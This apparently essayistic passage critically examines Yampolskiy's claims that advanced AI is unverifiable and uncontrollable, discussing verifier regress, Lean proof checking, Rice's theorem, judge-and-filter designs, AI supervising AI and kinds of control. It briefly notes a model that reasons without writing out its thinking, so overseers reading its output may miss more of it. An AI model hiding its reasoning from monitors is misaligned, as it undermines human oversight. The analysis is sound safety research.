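Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, is much more hopeful. Many researchers had come to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In one famous example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that these researchers misread the evidence, and estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of neuron responses in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the exact figure depends on what counts as one job. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less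 than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Both figures could be right, because someone can know what most neurons respond to without understanding how the network combines them.

Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what it writes may miss more of its thinking.

### Understanding proofs that AI has found

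Mathematics offers a different test, because AI systems have recently produced many proofs that no person had thought of. OpenAI released hundreds of results in October 2026, and Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on one of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture, found the AI's paper impossible to read without AI help. She described its central construction as "some alien craziness". But much of her complaint was about bad writing, and when she asked an OpenAI model to state one step clearly, it pieced together a statement from claims scattered across the paper. She also suspected that a more natural proof might exist, which would mean the difficulty lies in this proof rather than in the theorem.

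A month later, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The conjecture says, roughly, that if the value of a low-degree polynomial in many yes-or-no variables varies noticeably from input to input, then at least one variable has a noticeable influence on that value. By the time Aaronson (2026) reported the result in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, human experts had gone through the proof and understood it, and four of them had written an exposition. Aaronson did not yet understand the proof himself, and trusted it partly because those experts did.

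The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also from November, is harder to follow. It runs to 17.4 million lines of code for a proof checker. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 20 months to finish it, and would probably still not understand it. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to take years to distil the ideas.

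These cases are evidence against assuming that people can't understand a result because an AI found it, though none involves the kind of superintelligence Yampolskiy has in mind. They also concern only why a result is true. Experts who understand the Aaronson-Ambainis proof don't thereby know why the model tried that approach or how it would behave on another task. This hardly matters for a theorem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. But a refused mortgage or a false tip to the police comes with no such proof, so people need to know why the model did what it did.

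## Unverifiability, and the step to uncontrollability

A proof reassures people only if they trust whoever checked it, and Yampolskiy based his 2016 paper on this problem. He calls anything that checks a proof or a program a verifier, whether a person, a community of mathematicians or software. Any verifier can make mistakes, so it needs another verifier to check it, and so on without end. In practice the chain usually stops at a single human, whose brain nobody knows how to verify. He concludes that our confidence in a proof can keep rising but can never reach 100%, and that the same is true of software and AI.

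Adding checkers can still make a missed error very unlikely. Suppose a proof contains an error and each checker has a 1 in 10 chance of missing it. If three checkers work independently, the probability that they all miss it is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. Each additional independent checker makes this probability ten times smaller, though it never reaches zero.

Real checkers often share blind spots, though. Suppose everybody misses the same 2% of errors, perhaps because these depend on a lemma that everybody wrongly believes. Each checker still misses 10% of errors overall, but the share that all three miss is now

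0.02 + 0.98 × (0.08/0.98)³ ≈ 0.0205,

or about 1 in 49. That is twenty times worse than before, and any number of extra checkers with the same blind spot would never get it below 1 in 50.

The chance that an approved proof is wrong also depends on how many proofs are wrong to begin with. Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. If exactly a third of proofs are wrong, and three independent checkers approve one, the chance that it is wrong is

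(1/3 × 1/1000) / (1/3 × 1/1000 + 2/3) = 1/2001,

assuming that they never reject a correct proof. He accepts that probabilistic methods should be able to give us "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". The blind spots add a condition to this: after a while, the money has to go on a different kind of checker.

Yampolskiy argues that an AI can serve as a verifier, that nobody can completely verify a verifier, and that nobody can therefore completely verify an AI. This holds if "verify" means reaching total certainty, but then it also holds for a pocket calculator. In *On Controllability of AI*, he grants that people can verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe from its source code, and he calls such a program fully controllable and safe. By the standard of the regress they can't, because whoever reads the code might make a mistake. So the regress doesn't distinguish a superintelligence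 from a tic-tac-toe program. He also applies it to his own paper, which he says is "certainly not guaranteed to be correct, but probably is".

### Where the checking stops

Mathematicians have a practical way to end the regress. No researcher can personally verify everything, and Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean addresses this problem. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written as code. Its creator, de Moura (2026), stresses in *Lean* that it has a small trusted kernel, the part that confirms each step, and that other programs can check the proofs independently. The person or AI that wrote the proof can be careless or even dishonest, because the kernel should reject any step that doesn't follow. People still have to trust the kernel, the hardware and the axioms, but the kernel is small enough for many people to read, and separately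 written checkers are less likely to share its bugs.

This is useful when an AI writes the proof. Willison (2026) describes ten results by an unreleased OpenAI model, on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI published Lean versions alongside them and said each solution cost under $2,000, but did not say how many attempts failed. A tired reader can easily miss a wrong sign in a long proof, but a kernel rejects any step that changes a plus to a minus without justification.

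Even a flawless proof covers only its specification, the exact statement that somebody set out to prove. Engineers might prove that a warehouse robot stops whenever its sensor reports a person within two metres. The robot could still hit someone if a dirty sensor failed to detect them. Yampolskiy quotes a 1985 warning by Brian Cantwell Smith that a program "proven correct" may still not do what you intend. To prove that an AI acting in the world is harmless, somebody would have to define "harmless" formally and describe every relevant feature of the AI's surroundings. This seems a more serious obstacle than the regress, because adding checkers doesn't help if they are all checking the wrong statement.

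### Does Rice's theorem make AI unverifiable?

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy instead call unverifiability a corollary of Rice's theorem and mark it as proven, without qualification. The regress affects every check but takes away only certainty, whereas Rice's theorem rules out a method that is right about every program but leaves open what people can prove about any one of them. Brcic and Yampolskiy's definition of unverifiability also covers mathematical proofs, but Rice's theorem can't be the reason those are unverifiable. A formal proof is a finite list of steps, so a program can check them one by one and always finish.

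The best-known attempt to apply Rice's theorem to superintelligence is a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues. They concluded that nobody can ensure that a superintelligence won't harm people, but their conclusion depends on the assumption that it might run any program as part of its work.

CSER replied that engineers verify particular programs and can design them to be verified, and it also questioned this assumption. It argued that a person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but we don't call people unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for what they choose to compute. It added that a system that ran arbitrary programs wouldn't obviously deserve to be called superintelligent. Today's coding agents do run plenty of code that no person has read, so the worry isn't only theoretical, but developers can limit how long that code runs and what it can reach.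 CSER also grants that AI may be hard to predict in practice simply because it is complex, and considers this a great potential source of risk.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, raises a more technical objection. Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes, and much of what we want from an AI also depends on how the program computes it. For example, a program could write a secret into its memory, erase it, and then give a harmless answer. Its outputs would match those of a program that never touched the secret, but anyone watching its memory could have read the secret. Speed can also matter. Fox imagines a self-driving bus full of schoolchildren that has one second to choose between a cliff, a cyclist and an oncoming car. A program that reaches the right decision too late is not a moral driver, even if a faster program with identical outputs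 is.

If some programs have a property that includes a time limit, Rice's theorem doesn't cover that property, because useless loops can slow a program down without changing its outputs. Fox concludes that nobody has proved it undecidable whether a machine is contained, moral or intelligent. This conclusion rests partly on conjectures that morality and intelligence involve time limits. Fox doesn't claim that these properties are decidable, and notes that some properties the theorem doesn't cover are still undecidable.

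Safety with a time limit is one of them. Take any program P and write:

```
def delayed(y):
    simulate P for len(y) steps
    if P has stopped:
        unsafe_function()
    else:
        print("hello")
```

This program always finishes, within a time that depends on the length of its input. If P never halts, the program is harmless on every input. If P halts after a million steps, the program is harmless until somebody gives it an input a million characters long. A checker that could recognise every unsafe program of this sort would solve the halting problem. Turing's theorem rules out such a checker, though Fox is right that Rice's theorem doesn't.

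The `delayed` program is also a problem for a proposal by Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They want engineers to build AI from parts already proven to be aligned, using operations that preserve the proof, and to ensure that the whole system always halts. They argue that alignment is decidable for any system that is sure to halt. But `delayed` always halts, so halting isn't enough to make alignment decidable unless the inputs also have a limited size.

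In Melo and colleagues' main example, the number of possible inputs is finite. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, so if its input has *L* bits, a tester can try all 2^*L* possibilities. A message of 100 characters at 8 bits each would require 2⁸⁰⁰ tests, or more than 10²⁴⁰. Melo and colleagues admit that testing every input is infeasible in practice, and that a system can be decidable without being aligned.

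They also suggest a more practical approach, in which a "judge" program inspects each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. This guarantees that every output passes the judge, without anyone having to test all the possible inputs in advance. But writing the judge brings back the problem of specification. Agents also act in loops, and many small steps that each pass the judge could add up to something harmful.

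Gumbau Mezquita replies that a finite, halting design secures only the system as it is now. In this account, "unverifiability" means that no verifier can at once be always right, settle every case, and be fast enough to use. The paper concedes that exhaustive search can determine whether any single fixed, finite system is safe, though the search may take impossibly long. This is a large concession, because any AI on a real computer is a fixed, finite system at any given moment.

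Gumbau Mezquita argues that the limit returns when the system modifies itself. Suppose a rule turns each version of a program into the next. Some programs keep their safety status under this rule and others lose it, so keeping it is a non-trivial property, and Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can recognise it in every program. The proof requires that the rule turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that the result depend only on what the old program computed, not on how it was written. An AI that edits its own code would often break the second condition, because the same edit can have different effects on two programs that behave identically.

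Like the original theorem, this result concerns every program, not any particular one. Gumbau Mezquita nevertheless concludes that a system can have a lasting certificate of safety only if it has stopped changing what it computes, which seems too strong. A system could keep learning new answers forever while a fixed filter that it cannot edit checks each one. A single proof about the filter would then cover all later versions of the system. The paper allows for something like this, since the theorem no longer applies if designers restrict the changes a system may make to itself. Such restrictions would reduce the system's capacity for self-improvement, but no theorem shows by how much.

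Gumbau Mezquita argues that having one AI supervise another doesn't help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI must also be a general AI, and just as hard to certify. This argument is a formal version of the verifier regress. But Lean's kernel can check proofs written by AI systems far more complex than it is, because it examines only the proof. Designers could likewise require an AI to attach a proof of safety to each action. The AI would then be unable to take safe actions whose proofs were too complicated to check, and somebody would still have to specify what "safe" means.

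### The order "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy's conclusion that people cannot control advanced AI depends on what "control" means. In *On Controllability of AI*, he imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car obeys literally, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it uses common sense and pulls over first. Under aligned control, it tries to work out why the passenger wants to stop, perhaps to use a toilet, and drives to the next service station. Under delegated control, it decides for itself what is best for the passenger and may not stop at all.

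Yampolskiy's proof by paradox, which von Wendt and Ellen present in a LessWrong post summarizing the paper, concerns explicit control. An AI given the order "Disobey!" violates it either way, because obeying the order requires disobeying it, and disobeying it is also a violation. He took the idea from Gödel's proof and from the liar paradox ("This sentence is false").

The paradox shows that no agent can obey every order a person could put into words. But a car that stops and turns whenever its passengers tell it to, and fails only at "Disobey!", is under control in the ordinary sense. Its passengers can avoid the failure by not giving that order.

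In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy largely accept this. They mark the proof as not rigorous and as holding "under degenerate conditions". They point out that it would also apply to controlling a human, and even to controlling oneself. Someone who resolves to break this very resolution has created a puzzle but hasn't lost self-control. Brcic and Yampolskiy call for more research into whether the other three kinds of control are possible.

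Yampolskiy rejects delegated control because it leaves the AI in charge. His example is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what we would want if we knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy argues that the AI would then be serving this improved version of humanity, whose values might horrify us. He is right that we wouldn't be in control, but that doesn't settle whether we would be safe. Von Wendt and Ellen grant in their summary that losing control to an AI doesn't necessarily threaten our existence.

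That leaves implicit and aligned control, which are closest to what developers are trying to achieve. The summary dismisses both in one sentence, as compromises that trade control against safety and guarantee neither. A LessWrong reader objected that the sentence gives no support for the claim that nothing between the two extremes can work. The reader agreed that controlling a superintelligence poses severe problems, but thought the proof relied on unusual meanings of its key words. In other feedback, Linda Linsefors said the summary highlighted some of the paper's weakest parts and undersold its survey of impossibility results from other fields.

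Some of those results are weaker than they look. One is the good regulator theorem from control theory, which von Wendt and Ellen quote as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They add that people can't model a superintelligence. But according to *Impossibility Results in AI*, the theorem applies only to optimal control, not to control that is good enough. The summary also calls safety "the most non-trivial property possible", which suggests that Rice's theorem applies to it especially strongly, but non-triviality in Rice's sense has no degrees.

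### Who has to prove what?

Yampolskiy makes two claims in *On Controllability of AI* that are easy to confuse. He writes that nobody has proved that people can control advanced AI, even in principle, and that we don't know whether the problem is solvable. He also writes that he will show it is not solvable. We would expect to lack a proof that control is possible even if the problem were merely very hard. A proof that control is impossible would have to cover every possible design, as Yudkowsky pointed out in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. The arguments here do that only for perfect control or total certainty.

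But he also has an argument that doesn't need an impossibility proof. He thinks that anyone who says the control problem is solvable should have to prove it, ideally by showing how to solve it. We treat other dangerous technology this way, for example by requiring aircraft manufacturers to show that a new plane is safe. If a mistake with superintelligence could kill everyone, it seems reasonable to ask at least as much of the people building it. One could accept this argument and oppose building superintelligence for now, while believing that somebody may eventually learn to control it.

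Small risks also add up. If a system makes 1,000 important decisions, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A guarantee of 99.9% per decision would therefore be far too low, and Yampolskiy is right to worry about the gap between high confidence and certainty.

The burden of proof is useful only if a safe system could meet it, though. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy writes that there is no such thing as partial safety when our existence is at stake. If builders had to prove with certainty that a system was safe, the regress of verifiers would stop them even for a tic-tac-toe program, so we could learn nothing about superintelligence from their failure. The requirement could instead be to show that the total risk was below some agreed level. Brcic and Yampolskiy accept in *Impossibility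 Results in AI* that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, but they don't say what level of risk would be low enough.
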